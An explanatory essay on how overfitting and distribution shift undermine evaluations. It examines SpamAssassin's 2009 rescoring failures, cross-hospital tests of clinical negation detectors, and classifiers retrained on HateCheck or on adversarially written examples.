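Warren Togami, who was recruiting volunteers outside the English-speaking world, warned of the Japanese failure in August 2009 in the developers' discussion, SpamAssassin's *generate new scores for 3.3.0 release*. Three rules were matching large shares of legitimate Japanese mail: TVD_SPACE_RATIO matched 90% of it, PLING_QUERY 52% and GAPPY_SUBJECT 44%. As its name suggests, TVD_SPACE_RATIO depends on the amount of space in a text, and Japanese does not put spaces between words. The genetic algorithm had still given all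 three rules fairly high scores, which Togami attributed to the lack of Japanese mail in the collection.

In the following month's logs from volunteers, those labelled as Japanese contained only about 4,700 of 718,000 legitimate messages, or 0.65%. A rule that matched 90% of them would match only 0.6% of all the legitimate mail. Many of those messages would still score below the threshold of 5.0, and the search counts an error only when a message ends up on the wrong side of it. The algorithm could therefore improve its result by giving such a rule points, as long as the rule also pushed enough spam over the threshold. A Japanese user could have far more legitimate mail marked as spam, because the rule would match much of what they receive.

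This was also distribution shift, but it happened because the collection was too narrow. Few of the Japanese speakers who were receiving ordinary mail at the time contributed any of it to the collection.

The developers rewrote the rules, and two days after the first measurements all three had a false positive rate of 0%. That figure came from the same Japanese user's mail, so it was a score on development cases. Togami also asked one of his contributors for a few dozen messages that had triggered the rules, to add to the project's test suite. In October, TVD_SPACE_RATIO still matched 1.2% of the legitimate mail in the whole collection but only 0.8% of the spam, though these totals do not show how much of that mail was Japanese. Mark Martinec, who ran the scoring, cut the rule's score to 0.001 points.

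### What the random split could detect

SpamAssassin's instructions, *Running the GA to generate scores*, include a check that the mail is diverse enough to avoid overfitting. A script randomly chooses 90% of the messages for fitting the points and keeps the other 10% for testing. Developers then compare the error rates on the two parts, which should agree to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

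In November 2009 Martinec published these results for the new scores:

| Tests switched on | False positives, scoring set | False positives, held out | Missed spam, scoring set | Missed spam, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.16% | 1.23% | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| Network only | 0.10% | 0.17% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Bayesian only | 0.15% | 0.17% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.07% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

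An undated statistics file from Apache shows the same close agreement, with false positive rates of 1.10% and 1.14% and missed spam of 19.4% and 19.3%.

The agreement is striking given how many score sets the program tried. In three of Martinec's four November runs, it replaced 33 candidate sets in each of 14,000 rounds, or about 460,000 candidates per run, all evaluated on the same half a million messages. But the program could adjust only the rules' points, mostly within narrow ranges, so it had little room to fit chance patterns in so many messages.

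The last row shows a trace of overfitting. At the scoring set's false positive rate, the 21,186 held-out legitimate messages would have produced four or five false positives, but they produced 15. Chance would rarely cause a difference that large, but the gap is only 0.05 percentage points, so reuse did the filter very little harm.

This comparison could not reveal either fault. The mail was from early 2007, so neither the random tenth nor the other nine tenths contained legitimate messages from 2010. A random split also puts about the same small share of Japanese mail in both parts, so points that suit everyone else's mail look equally good on both. The split tests whether the points carry over to more mail from the same people in the same period, so it can measure adaptive overfitting but not distribution shift.

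Holding out all the mail of some contributors could have exposed the Japanese problem, if any of them received mail in Japanese. The flaw in the date rule was harder to catch, because before 2010 even a test on later mail would not have revealed it. Someone had to read the rule, as Maguire did, or run it on legitimate messages with their dates moved forward.

### A check on other mail

Togami tested the new scores on recent mail from his own contributors, about 30,000 legitimate messages and 23,000 spam messages in the logs of 7 November 2009. With all tests on, the old scores gave a false positive rate of 0.18% and missed 9.6% of the spam. The new scores raised these rates to 0.36% and 9.9%.

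Both sets of scores missed far more spam on this mail than the 1.2% the new scores had missed on held-out mail. The old scores did almost as badly as the new ones, so most of that gap must come from the mail itself. Some of the mail was newer than the main collection and all of it came from a few people, so the result doesn't show whether the gap arose because mail had changed over time or because this sample came from so few people. The doubling of false positives counts against the new scores in particular.

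Katz had meanwhile listed rules that had substantial scores although they matched legitimate mail more often than spam. FUZZY_CPILL, for example, was worth up to 2.4 points, yet in one November check it matched 0.25% of legitimate mail and 0.005% of spam. As with the Japanese mail, the algorithm could assign these scores because extra points do no measurable harm to a legitimate message that stays below 5.0. They can do harm later if another rule starts to misfire on the same message.

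Togami cut 11 such rules to almost nothing and ran the filter on all the submitted logs:

| Scores | False positives | Missed spam |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10% | 1.72% |
| New, as the algorithm chose them | 0.12% | 2.16% |
| New, with 11 rules cut by hand | 0.05% | 1.74% |

The algorithm's choice of scores still came last, even though these logs included the mail used for fitting. Martinec had fitted the scores to a sample that limited spam from the two largest contributors and left out old messages. The full logs mixed the same sources in different proportions, which was enough to change which scores were best. Togami also chose the cuts after looking at the data, so the last row is not an independent test of them.

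### The project's defences

Setting points by hand is one way the project limits overfitting by its scoring program. A developer in the 3.3.0 discussion warned that the genetic algorithm "will overfit to the training data" unless people set the points of unsafe rules by hand. The developers had done this in 2007, when the algorithm deducted more points for senders on a low-trust list of good mail servers than for those on the medium-trust list. They restored deductions of 1, 4 and 8 points for low, medium and high trust. Together with a few other manual changes, this let slightly more spam through but reduced false positives. After the date failure, Mason wrote on jmason.ie that the algorithm should not give so many points to a simple rule unless a person had vetted it.

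The project also limits what goes into the collection. SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* asks volunteers to leave out spam older than two months and legitimate mail older than six years. It asks for a representative mix, including spam that is easy to catch, and warns that a collection of legitimate mail made up only of reported false positives will produce bad data.

Volunteers run the current rules on their recent mail every night. According to SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs*, the project uses the results to evaluate rules and generate the scores it sends out through its update service. New rules enter or leave the active set according to their accuracy in these checks. In 2009, however, the frequent rescoring covered only about half of the rules. The developers kept the rest fixed because the fresher data came from a smaller sample, and a few volunteers taking a week off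 could have skewed every score.

Nightly checks would have exposed the date rule only on the first day of 2010. Once someone had published a repair, the update service could deliver it within hours, but only to people who used the service. Linux Magazine's *SpamAssassin 3.3.0 Splits Off Rules* reported that version 3.3.0, released later that January, made separate rule updates standard.

The project still works this way, and its rule updates continue to depend on volunteers who sort their own mail. As of June 2026, its latest release was version 4.0.2, from 30 August 2025, and its developers were mainly fixing bugs. The board minutes in the Apache Software Foundation's *SpamAssassin* describe activity as low to moderate, with 32 people able to change the code and none added since March 2024. In May 2025 the project began accepting contributions through GitHub, a code-sharing site, to attract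 more developers.

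## Negation in medical notes: rules and learned models tested on the same four collections

Testing SpamAssassin on a random held-out tenth of its mail could not reveal what the whole collection lacked. Researchers who work on medical text have run a test that can reveal such gaps, by scoring the same detectors on notes from several institutions. Each detector takes one mention of a symptom, disease or other medical term and decides whether the note negates it, as in "no wheezing". The negated mentions are the target cases.

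A hospital that searches its records for patients with wheezing needs to detect negation, or it will also retrieve patients whose doctor ruled wheezing out. Negative statements are common. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, examined 6,000 radiology reports from a Taiwanese hospital and found that 39% of the important diagnostic keywords were in negative statements or in speculation unrelated to any abnormal finding.

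### How NegEx works

NegEx, which Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, is a set of hand-written rules. Skeppstedt (2011), in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, describes its three lists of phrases:

- phrases that negate a term after them, such as "no signs of",
- phrases that negate a term before them, such as "unlikely", and
- phrases that resemble negations but don't negate anything, such as "not certain if".

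NegEx marks a term as negated if a phrase from the first or second list appears within six words of it and on the correct side. A second version added conjunctions that end this window early, so that in "no fever but severe cough" the "no" applies only to the fever.

In "Extremities showed no cyanoses", "no" comes directly before "cyanoses" (bluish skin), and NegEx correctly marks the term as negated. Weng and colleagues give "No change of tumor" as a sentence that rules of this kind can misread. The radiologist means that the tumor is still there, but the basic rule marks it as absent because "no" stands three words before "tumor". A builder can fix this by adding "no change" to the third list. If the list contains only that exact phrase, the rule will still misread variants such as "no appreciable change of tumor".

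Chapman's team first evaluated NegEx on discharge summaries from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. On 500 sentences that contained a trigger phrase, precision was 84.5% and recall was 82.4%. Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") produced 82% of the correct detections, and 20 of NegEx's 35 phrases never occurred. A few rules were enough for a good score on these notes, but the evaluation did not test the 20 unused phrases.

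Skeppstedt translated the phrases into Swedish and got a precision of 75.2% on 558 sentences. One trigger, *icke* ("non-"), was wrong all seven times it appeared, because it was part of the name of a disease the patient had, as in "non-allergic asthma". Removing it and adding a rule for *utan*, which can mean either "without" or "but", raised precision to 77.9%. Both changes are sensible, but Skeppstedt found the errors and measured the gain on the same sentences, so 77.9% is a score on development cases.

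### One set of rules and one learning method

By 2014, published negation detectors had F1 scores of 80 to 95 (out of 100) on their builders' chosen data, and many specialists considered the problem solved. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation’s Not Solved*, tested this belief on four collections that people had labelled by hand:

| Collection | Where the text came from | Share of mentions negated |
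|---|---|---|
| SHARPn | Radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Group Health Cooperative | Under 10% |
| i2b2 | Mostly discharge summaries, from Partners Healthcare, Beth Israel Deaconess and Pittsburgh | About 20% |
| MiPACQ | Online medical articles, doctors' questions, and Mayo Clinic notes on colon cancer | Under 10% |
| NegEx Test Set | Six kinds of report from Pittsburgh | 21% |

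They ran an existing implementation of NegEx without changing its rules. They also trained a support vector machine, a classifier that learns how much weight to give each feature of the text around a mention. Its features included nearby words, known negation phrases and grammatical links. Both detectors received the correct medical terms in advance, so the scores measure only how well they recognized negation.

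| Detector (F1) | SHARPn | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx, unmodified | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Model trained on the same collection | 93.5 | 93.6 | 73.6 | – |
| Model trained on SHARPn | – | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| Model trained on i2b2 | 74.7 | – | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Model trained on MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | – | 59.3 |
| Model trained on the NegEx Test Set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | – |
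| Model trained on the other three | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

The NegEx Test Set has no separate training portion, so the learned model cannot be trained on that collection and then fairly tested on it. The last row is an example of leave-one-source-out testing.

NegEx scored 95.3 on notes from the hospital where its developers had worked and between 62.3 and 82.1 on notes from elsewhere. The learned model showed a similar drop, scoring 93.5 on SHARPn after training on other SHARPn notes but 58.6 to 79.0 after training on different collections.

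However, comparing one detector's scores across collections exaggerates the failure, partly because negated mentions are rarer in some collections, which lowers F1 as it did for the spam filter. Suppose NegEx had 95.3% precision and recall on its own test set, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.2%. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same in a collection where only 4% to 9% of mentions are negated, as in the SHARPn and MiPACQ test portions, F1 would still fall to between 85 and 92. This explains some of NegEx's lost points, but far from all.

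Some collections are also harder for every detector, so comparing detectors on the same collection is safer, because the mentions and the share of negations are identical. NegEx scored 31 points below the locally trained model on SHARPn and 11.5 points below it on i2b2, but only about two points below it on MiPACQ. Most of NegEx's 24-point drop between its own test set and MiPACQ therefore probably comes from the difficulty of the MiPACQ text.

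Learned models did not reliably beat rules on collections they had not been trained on. On i2b2, NegEx scored 82.1, in the middle of the scores for models trained on other collections. On every collection, at least one of these models matched or beat NegEx, but a hospital without labelled notes would not have known which one to choose. Training on the other three collections together gave the best score among these models on SHARPn and i2b2. On the NegEx Test Set, the same approach scored 69.9, while training on i2b2 alone scored 95.4.

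The test portions of SHARPn and MiPACQ each contain fewer than 160 negated mentions, compared with 3,609 in i2b2, so sampling noise makes small differences in scores on these two collections hard to interpret. Most of the differences on MiPACQ could be due to chance, but the gap on SHARPn between the locally trained model and the best outside model is too large for that.

### Why more training data stopped helping

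Wu and colleagues checked whether the models had too few training examples. They trained the classifier on random portions of the i2b2 training data, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%, and averaged five runs at each size. The score on i2b2's own test portion was still rising slowly at 100%, while the scores on SHARPn and MiPACQ levelled off after about 20%.

The i2b2 labels beyond the first fifth improved the model's fit to i2b2 but had no visible benefit on the other two collections. A builder who looked only at i2b2 scores would have seen a reason to keep labelling i2b2 notes.

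The features that best predicted negation may explain this. In all four collections, the strongest involved the word "no" near the medical term or grammatically linked to it. Even a small sample contains plenty of these easy cases. Other cues are specific to certain kinds of note. In notes about a conversation with a patient, doctors often write that the patient "denies" a symptom. Having "denies" among the ten words before a term was the 12th most predictive feature in MiPACQ and the 22nd in i2b2, but only the 1,195th in SHARPn. Radiologists report on images and rarely quote the patient, and SHARPn's breast cancer notes contain a single example, of a patient denying smoking. A model trained on SHARPn therefore has almost no chance to learn this cue, even if its builders add many more such notes.

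Wu and colleagues use these results to argue that negation detection can be optimized for a particular source but has not been solved in general. Doctors negate terms in a limited number of ways, so a team with labelled notes from one source can soon reach an F1 above 90 there, by adjusting rules or by training, but this does not give the team a detector that works on notes from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues advise labelling local notes or adapting the rules locally, and they acknowledge that this optimizes for each new source and leaves the general problem open. Adapting a model with unlabelled local notes would take less labelling work, but Miller, Bethard and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection*, found that several methods of doing this brought only modest gains and performed well below locally trained models.

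Reuse of test cases probably explains little of the lost performance. Developers had refined the NegEx rules on 120 other Pittsburgh reports, and the learned model trained on separate portions of each collection, so the high scores on familiar sources come from held-out cases. The losses on other sources come mainly from distribution shift, because each collection is narrow and the sources differ in hospital, specialty and type of text. Wu and colleagues did not count the fixes behind NegEx or compare early and late versions of its rules, so their results show that performance does not transfer well between sources, but not whether repeated fixing made this worse.

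### Different labels as a rival explanation

A detector can also score lower on a new collection because the collection's annotators defined the right answer differently. The i2b2 guidelines count "afebrile" (without fever) as a negated mention, while those of the other three collections require a separate negating word such as "no". NegEx looks for such words outside the term, so its answer for "afebrile" counts as an error in i2b2 even when it works as its developers intended.

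Wu and colleagues counted 299 single-word terms of this kind among 3,609 negated mentions in i2b2, or 8.3%. If NegEx missed all of them, crediting it with them would raise its F1 from 82.1 to about 87. The locally trained model scored 93.6, so this difference in labelling could explain at most about two fifths of the gap.

The guidelines also differ on what counts as a medical term. i2b2 labels only medical problems, while SHARPn and MiPACQ include body parts, drugs and procedures. The NegEx Test Set treats a whole statement such as "Right ventricular function is normal" as one term. Wu and colleagues compared scores by term length and type, but neither explained the losses. SHARPn and MiPACQ have similar guidelines, yet a model trained on MiPACQ scored 20 points below the local model on SHARPn. The model trained on i2b2 scored 95.4 on the NegEx Test Set despite the different guidelines,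 perhaps because both collections include Pittsburgh notes. Since nobody had labelled the same notes under two sets of guidelines, the study could not measure the effect of labelling directly.

van Aken, Trajanovska and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Notes*, came closer by keeping the guidelines fixed. They started from BERT, a language model that researchers can train further for a particular task, and trained medical versions of it on i2b2. They then labelled 5,000 mentions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, according to i2b2's guidelines. The best model's F1 for absent conditions was 0.972 on i2b2. On MIMIC-III it was 0.977 for radiology reports, 0.939 for discharge summaries, 0.900 for nurses' letters and 0.892 for physicians' letters.

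These losses, of at most eight points, are much smaller than those on SHARPn in 2014. Matching labels may be one reason, but the model was also stronger and had already processed MIMIC-III text, without the labels, in its general training. *Clinical Text Summarization with Syntax-Based Negation and Semantic Concept Identification* (2020) notes that MIMIC-III comes from Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied part of i2b2. The two lowest scores were calculated from only 66 and 59 absent conditions. Within existing collections, van Aken and colleagues traced about 45% of the model's errors to inconsistent labels. Annotators had marked conditions after phrases such as "consistent with" sometimes as present and sometimes as possible.

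Argüello-González, Aquino-Esperanza and colleagues (2023), in *Negation recognition in clinical natural language processing*, combined NegEx rules with a small neural network for Spanish notes. The system seems to have transferred without loss to records from another source, where F1 for terms that a note did not affirm was 0.86, compared with 0.85 on their own test notes. F1 was higher on two public collections, at 0.99 and 0.96, but these scores are weaker evidence of transfer. The public test sets contained no affirmed terms, so false positives were impossible and the sets measure only recall, which was 0.99 and 0.93. Before scoring the second collection, the researchers also removed terms that its guidelines counted as negated and theirs did not, including the Spanish for "afebrile".

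### Language models on notes from other hospitals

Newer detectors still have this problem on some collections. *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports* (Su, Babore and Kahn, 2024) tested two ready-made systems on 984 reports from a large American health system. The rule-based medspaCy had an F1 of 0.492, while CAN-BERT, a model trained on i2b2 and MIMIC-III, had an F1 of 0.777. Both had a recall of about 79%, but 36% of medspaCy's flags were correct, compared with 77% of CAN-BERT's. Labelling may have lowered medspaCy's score here too, because the annotators counted "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated. CAN-BERT also had a small advantage because Su and colleagues chose its threshold on the same reports.

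In *Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025), Bai, Xu and colleagues reported a smaller decline for BERT models that detect whether a patient has a symptom of long COVID. F1 was 0.82 at the hospital that supplied the local training notes and 0.76 at ten other sites. Some errors came from inconsistent labels, and others from page layouts in which wide spaces separated "negative for" from the symptoms it applied to.

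General-purpose language models can avoid part of the labelling problem because users can define a correct answer in the prompt. In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the criteria that human reviewers use to decide whether a note records a symptom. They tried 20 combinations of prompt and output format on 103 notes from Boston Children's Hospital, then tested the best one on 202 other notes from the same hospital, where F1 was 91.4. With no local adjustment, F1 was 94.0 on 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana. The task was to find 11 respiratory symptoms that patients had, which required more than recognizing negation, but the result is still good evidence that a detector can keep its performance at new hospitals.

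*Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* describes a language model fine-tuned on notes from Bern to label patients' additional illnesses. Its average F1 was 0.92 in Bern but 0.88 on American discharge summaries.

The most recent direct test of negation comes from the Taiwanese hospital. In October 2026, Weng, Huang and colleagues reported in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* that GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.974 with ten worked examples in its prompt, while the best model trained on 4,200 locally labelled reports reached 0.985. All the reports came from three branches of one hospital, and the labels suited its alert system, so some speculative statements counted as negations. The researchers expect performance to vary with reporting style at other institutions.

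Weng and colleagues also tried to improve the results of two other language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, by adding notes to the prompt about the patterns each model missed most often. On about 80 reports, F1 rose from 0.836 to 0.858 for Qwen but fell from 0.878 to 0.858 for Gemma. They had used the same reports to write the notes, so both results are scores on development cases.

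## Text classifiers trained on their failures: one fixed test suite, then new failures every round

Most of the negation studies compared finished detectors on different collections. To measure how far a repair transfers, researchers have to repair a detector themselves and test it on cases increasingly unlike those used for the repair. Several teams have done this with text classifiers. Some trained on a fixed suite of difficult cases, while others repeatedly asked people to write new cases to fool the latest version of the model and then retrained it.

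### HateCheck and what it covers

HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 short English texts for testing hate speech detectors. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, describe how they chose its contents by reviewing known errors of such detectors and interviewing 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. The suite covers 29 functions, each of which is one kind of text that a detector should classify correctly. Eighteen are forms of hate and 11 are harmless texts that resemble hate. The functions fall into 11 classes, as in these examples:

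| Class | Function | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Negated positive statement | "[Group] lives do not matter." | Hateful |
| Negation | Negated hateful statement | "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful |
| Counter speech | Objection to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | Not hateful |
| Spelling variations | Swapped letters | "I haet [group]." | Hateful |

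The detectors the team tried did badly. Two BERT models trained on tweets classified 63% and 60% of the cases correctly. Calling every text hateful would have scored 69%, the share of cases that are hateful. Perspective, a commercial system from Google's Jigsaw unit, got 77% right overall but only 4% of the negated hateful statements. Röttger and colleagues suggest that builders could add training cases modelled on the functions their detector fails, but warn that this might introduce new biases.

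### Training on part of the suite

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tested a direct version of this idea. They trained BERT on one of two collections of tweets, then trained it further on part of HateCheck. They repeated the experiment with different material held out of the HateCheck training portion:

- a random selection of cases,
- each of the 29 functions in turn,
- each of the seven groups that the texts mention, in turn, and
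- each of the 11 classes in turn.

Accuracy on held-out cases, functions and groups was higher with the extra training than with training on tweets alone. Accuracy on held-out classes fell slightly, but this may be due to chance. If the extra training had made no difference there, gaps at least that large would still have appeared 72% of the time for one tweet collection and 17% for the other. Performance on ordinary tweets fell by more than chance would explain.

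Much of this pattern comes from how Röttger and colleagues built the suite. They wrote most cases as templates and filled in the names of the seven groups, so a typical sentence exists in seven versions. If half of all cases go into training, there is a 98% chance, or 1 − (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, that they include at least one of the other six versions of a given test sentence. A good score on randomly held-out cases is therefore almost a score on the training data. When a whole group is held out, the model has still trained on the same sentences about other groups, so it only has to treat the new name like the old ones.

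That kind of transfer is useful because HateCheck omits many groups that people attack. For example, the suite does not cover men, but the extra training raised the classifier's estimated probability that one abusive tweet about men was hateful from 21% to 98%.

Success on held-out functions is harder to interpret. In eight of the 11 classes, which contain 22 of the 29 functions, all functions within a class have the same correct answer. Suppose the researchers hold out the function with missing letters. The other four spelling functions stay in training, and the correct answer for all five is "hateful". A model that has learned to label odd spelling as hateful will pass the held-out function without having learned anything about what the texts mean.

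One tweet suggests that training on HateCheck taught a model to treat spaces between letters as a sign of hate. Its writer asked for a scholarship and put a space after almost every letter. The model trained on tweets gave it a 98.5% probability of being harmless, but after training on HateCheck that probability was 1.4%. All 760 of the suite's cases with altered spelling are hateful, including 173 with spaces between letters. Röttger and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts for slurs, swearing and negation, but not for altered spelling. This omission does little damage when people use HateCheck only as a test, but a detector trained on the suite can learn to use altered spelling as a shortcut for identifying hate.

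Luz de Araujo and Roth measured performance on tweets with macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones. Before the extra training, macro F1 was about 70% and 72% on the two collections. Only 5.8% and 5.0% of these tweets are hateful, compared with 69% of HateCheck, so even a small increase in the false positive rate noticeably lowers the F1 for hateful tweets. The test portion of the smaller collection has roughly 140 hateful tweets and 2,300 others, so an increase of one percentage point means another 23 tweets are wrongly flagged.

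The losses on unseen classes and on tweets come mainly from distribution shift caused by narrow data collection. Later changes in the world don't explain the losses on tweets, since both tweet collections were older than the suite.

### The same experiment with other suites

*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) extended the experiment to three other tasks. BERT models had to judge whether a film review was positive, decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing, or find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. Each task had a large set of ordinary examples and a test suite sorted into functions and classes, as in HateCheck.

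After normal training, further training on the suite alone lowered the score on ordinary examples in all three tasks. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 82.3% on film reviews and from 91.3% to 89.4% on Quora questions. On Wikipedia passages, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, even though the model did very well on the suite.

Some of the reading tests add a typing error to a question and require that the answer stay the same. A model can pass such a test by giving the same useless answer both times. Some of the trained models did this, returning the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. They gave the same kinds of answers on ordinary passages, yet answered the suite's template questions almost perfectly. In 2022 Luz de Araujo and Roth had wondered whether tests of this kind could prevent shortcuts like the one for spaced-out letters, but here training on the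 tests created another shortcut.

Mixing ordinary examples into the second stage of training prevented most of the damage. The scores on ordinary examples were then 90.8%, 91.8% and 83.4%, close to where they had started. With that protection in place, the experiment shows how far the gains on the suite reached. The scores below are the harmonic mean of the share of suite tests passed and the score on ordinary examples:

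| Task | Before training on the suite | Functions in training | Held-out functions | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Quora questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Wikipedia passages | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Scores on familiar functions rose by about 20 points in every task, so testing only on those functions would have hidden the differences between tasks. On held-out functions, the gain was 17 points for film reviews, between four and five for Quora questions and less than one for Wikipedia passages. On held-out classes, scores rose seven points for film reviews and one point for Quora questions, but fell four points for Wikipedia passages.

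Training on a related function can be worse than training on nothing similar. In the Quora suite, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. These pairs come from two functions whose templates are nearly identical but whose correct answers are opposite. A model trained on only one of them can learn to give the same answer for every pair with swapped names, and it then gets every case in the other function wrong. When the researchers held out the whole class containing both functions, the model did better on these cases because it had no chance to learn the false rule.

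Luz de Araujo and Roth concluded that builders should not yet train on such suites. Some training methods improved the average score, and training on a mixture of ordinary and suite examples gave the most consistent results, but no method worked best on every task.

### Twenty rounds of new failures

A fixed suite contains only the failures its makers thought of. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when people keep looking for new failures. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. For example, a passage about the physicist Michael Faraday implies that his mother was named Margaret, but not that his wife was named Margaret Hastwell.

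The team chose ten varied passages from old books and repeated three steps for 20 rounds:

1. Paid workers wrote statements about a passage and saw the model's answer to each. They earned a bonus for every statement that fooled the model and passed a later check.
2. Other workers labelled the statements without seeing the original labels, and the team discarded those with too little agreement.
3. The team retrained the model on everything collected so far and gave the new version to the workers.

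Each round produced 550 statements before checking. The training data included both statements that fooled the model and statements that didn't. For comparison, a second group of workers tried to fool a model that the team never updated, and a third group wrote statements without a model.

Three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote the test set, about 980 statements on the same ten passages, without using a model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the updated models made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It was right 84.4% of the time, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary statements. Individual human labellers averaged 93.2%.

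Over the first four rounds, ordinary statements gave the most accurate model. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on attempted failures kept improving and eventually overtook it. The difficult statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value because buying more ordinary ones had stopped helping.

The team also found that statements written against the updated models were longer, used more distinct word pairs (25,600 against 23,300 in equal samples) and resembled one another less. They also offered fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the statement, not the passage, could guess the right label for 69.7% of them, compared with 75.4% of ordinary statements.

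The gains did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two standard inference tests with other texts, all three trained models did about as well as the starting model. The final models had around 700 training statements for each passage, so the experiment shows that repeated collection can cover a small set of passages well, including statements by new writers.

### Results after one to four rounds

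Shorter experiments had given less encouraging results. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a single round in which they randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for fooling a model or with no model to fool. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other questions of that kind, but worse on 12 datasets from other sources.

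The study also compared three training sets of equal size, and the results show the cost of keeping only the failures. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and tested it on questions from an existing ordinary dataset:

| Training questions | Exactly correct answers | With 23,100 ordinary examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Random sample of all attempts to fool BERT | 50.6% | 72.8% |
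| Written without a model | 51.0% | 73.0% |

Asking people to look for failures did almost no harm on this test, but discarding every attempt that failed to fool the model lowered the score by nine points. Adding ordinary examples from the same dataset as the test removed the difference. On the 12 outside datasets, however, models trained on difficult questions still tended to do worse after a similar addition.

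Wallace and colleagues expected many rounds to overcome the weakness that Kaushik and colleagues had found. The rounds partly did so, because the model improved on statements that nobody had written to fool it. But those statements were about familiar passages, whereas the 12 datasets came from elsewhere. On outside texts, the 20 rounds gave no advantage either. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest.

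In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds on hate speech detection. They started with a RoBERTa model trained on 11 public datasets, and 20 trained annotators wrote about 10,000 texts per round to fool the current version. From the second round on, half of the texts were minimal edits that reversed another text's correct label, for example by changing the target from a racial group to the local council. In the second round, the annotators also received a list of known weaknesses of hate speech detectors.

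The share of texts that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%. This figure is hard to interpret because the annotators were also becoming more skilled. The test set from the fourth round allows a fairer comparison, since none of the four models had trained on texts from that round:

| Training data | Macro F1 on the fourth round's test set |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | 60.9 |
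| Plus round 1 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 76.0 |

The first 11,000 texts did not improve the score here, but the next 10,000 raised it by 14 points. The minimal edits and the list of weaknesses probably helped, but the test set also contained minimal edits, and the team gave the second round's texts extra weight in training. The last gain is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. It may understate the improvement, because the annotators in that round were trying to fool the last model specifically.

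Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. Vidgen and colleagues advise caution about this result because their list of weaknesses overlaps with the ones HateCheck tests, and the two projects shared two researchers. Only 21 of their texts matched HateCheck cases word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation, but the model was trained on many of the same failure types.

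Human-written examples can be as narrow as those generated from templates. Some annotators kept inserting different groups into one sentence pattern, which the team banned after the second round. Performance also dropped substantially when the researchers held out all the texts by certain annotators, so they drew about half of every test set from people whose texts were not in training. All the rounds still consisted of invented texts, about half of them hateful, so the scores do not measure how often the model would flag innocent posts on a real platform, where hate is rare.

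### Repairs that break other things

A repair can also make a detector fail on cases it used to get right. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted both the cases fixed and the cases broken after every repair, though it studied an AI agent instead of a detector. The agent was a language model that used software tools to edit spreadsheets, following written instructions. The model examined its own attempts at tasks and proposed patches, meaning edits to these instructions.

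Their recommended method merges all the patches at once, favouring advice that recurs across many tasks. They also tried adding one patch at a time over ten steps, each time testing the patches with the most support on a small set of tasks and keeping the best. In one step, 57 tasks went from failure to success and 21 from success to failure; in another, the counts were 26 and 46. Accuracy typically rose for a few steps, then levelled off, and always stayed below the accuracy from merging all the patches at once.

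Ni and colleagues give two reasons. Patches had side effects on tasks they were not meant to change, and later patches often repeated advice already in the instructions. Chance probably contributed too. The test for choosing a patch used only 32 tasks, which gives a standard error of almost nine percentage points at a pass rate near 50%, so the winning patch may have won by chance. The agent's results also varied between runs. With the unpatched instructions, the larger model's pass rate had a standard deviation of eight points across three runs, so some tasks would have changed from success to failure without any edit.

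The team also compared merging with a simpler process that edits the instructions after every failed task, without testing the edits. The larger model's pass rate rose from 48.3% with the starting instructions to 61.8% with successive edits and 65.8% with a merged set. For a smaller model, successive edits did slightly better than merging on two of three measures. Merging took about three minutes instead of an hour.

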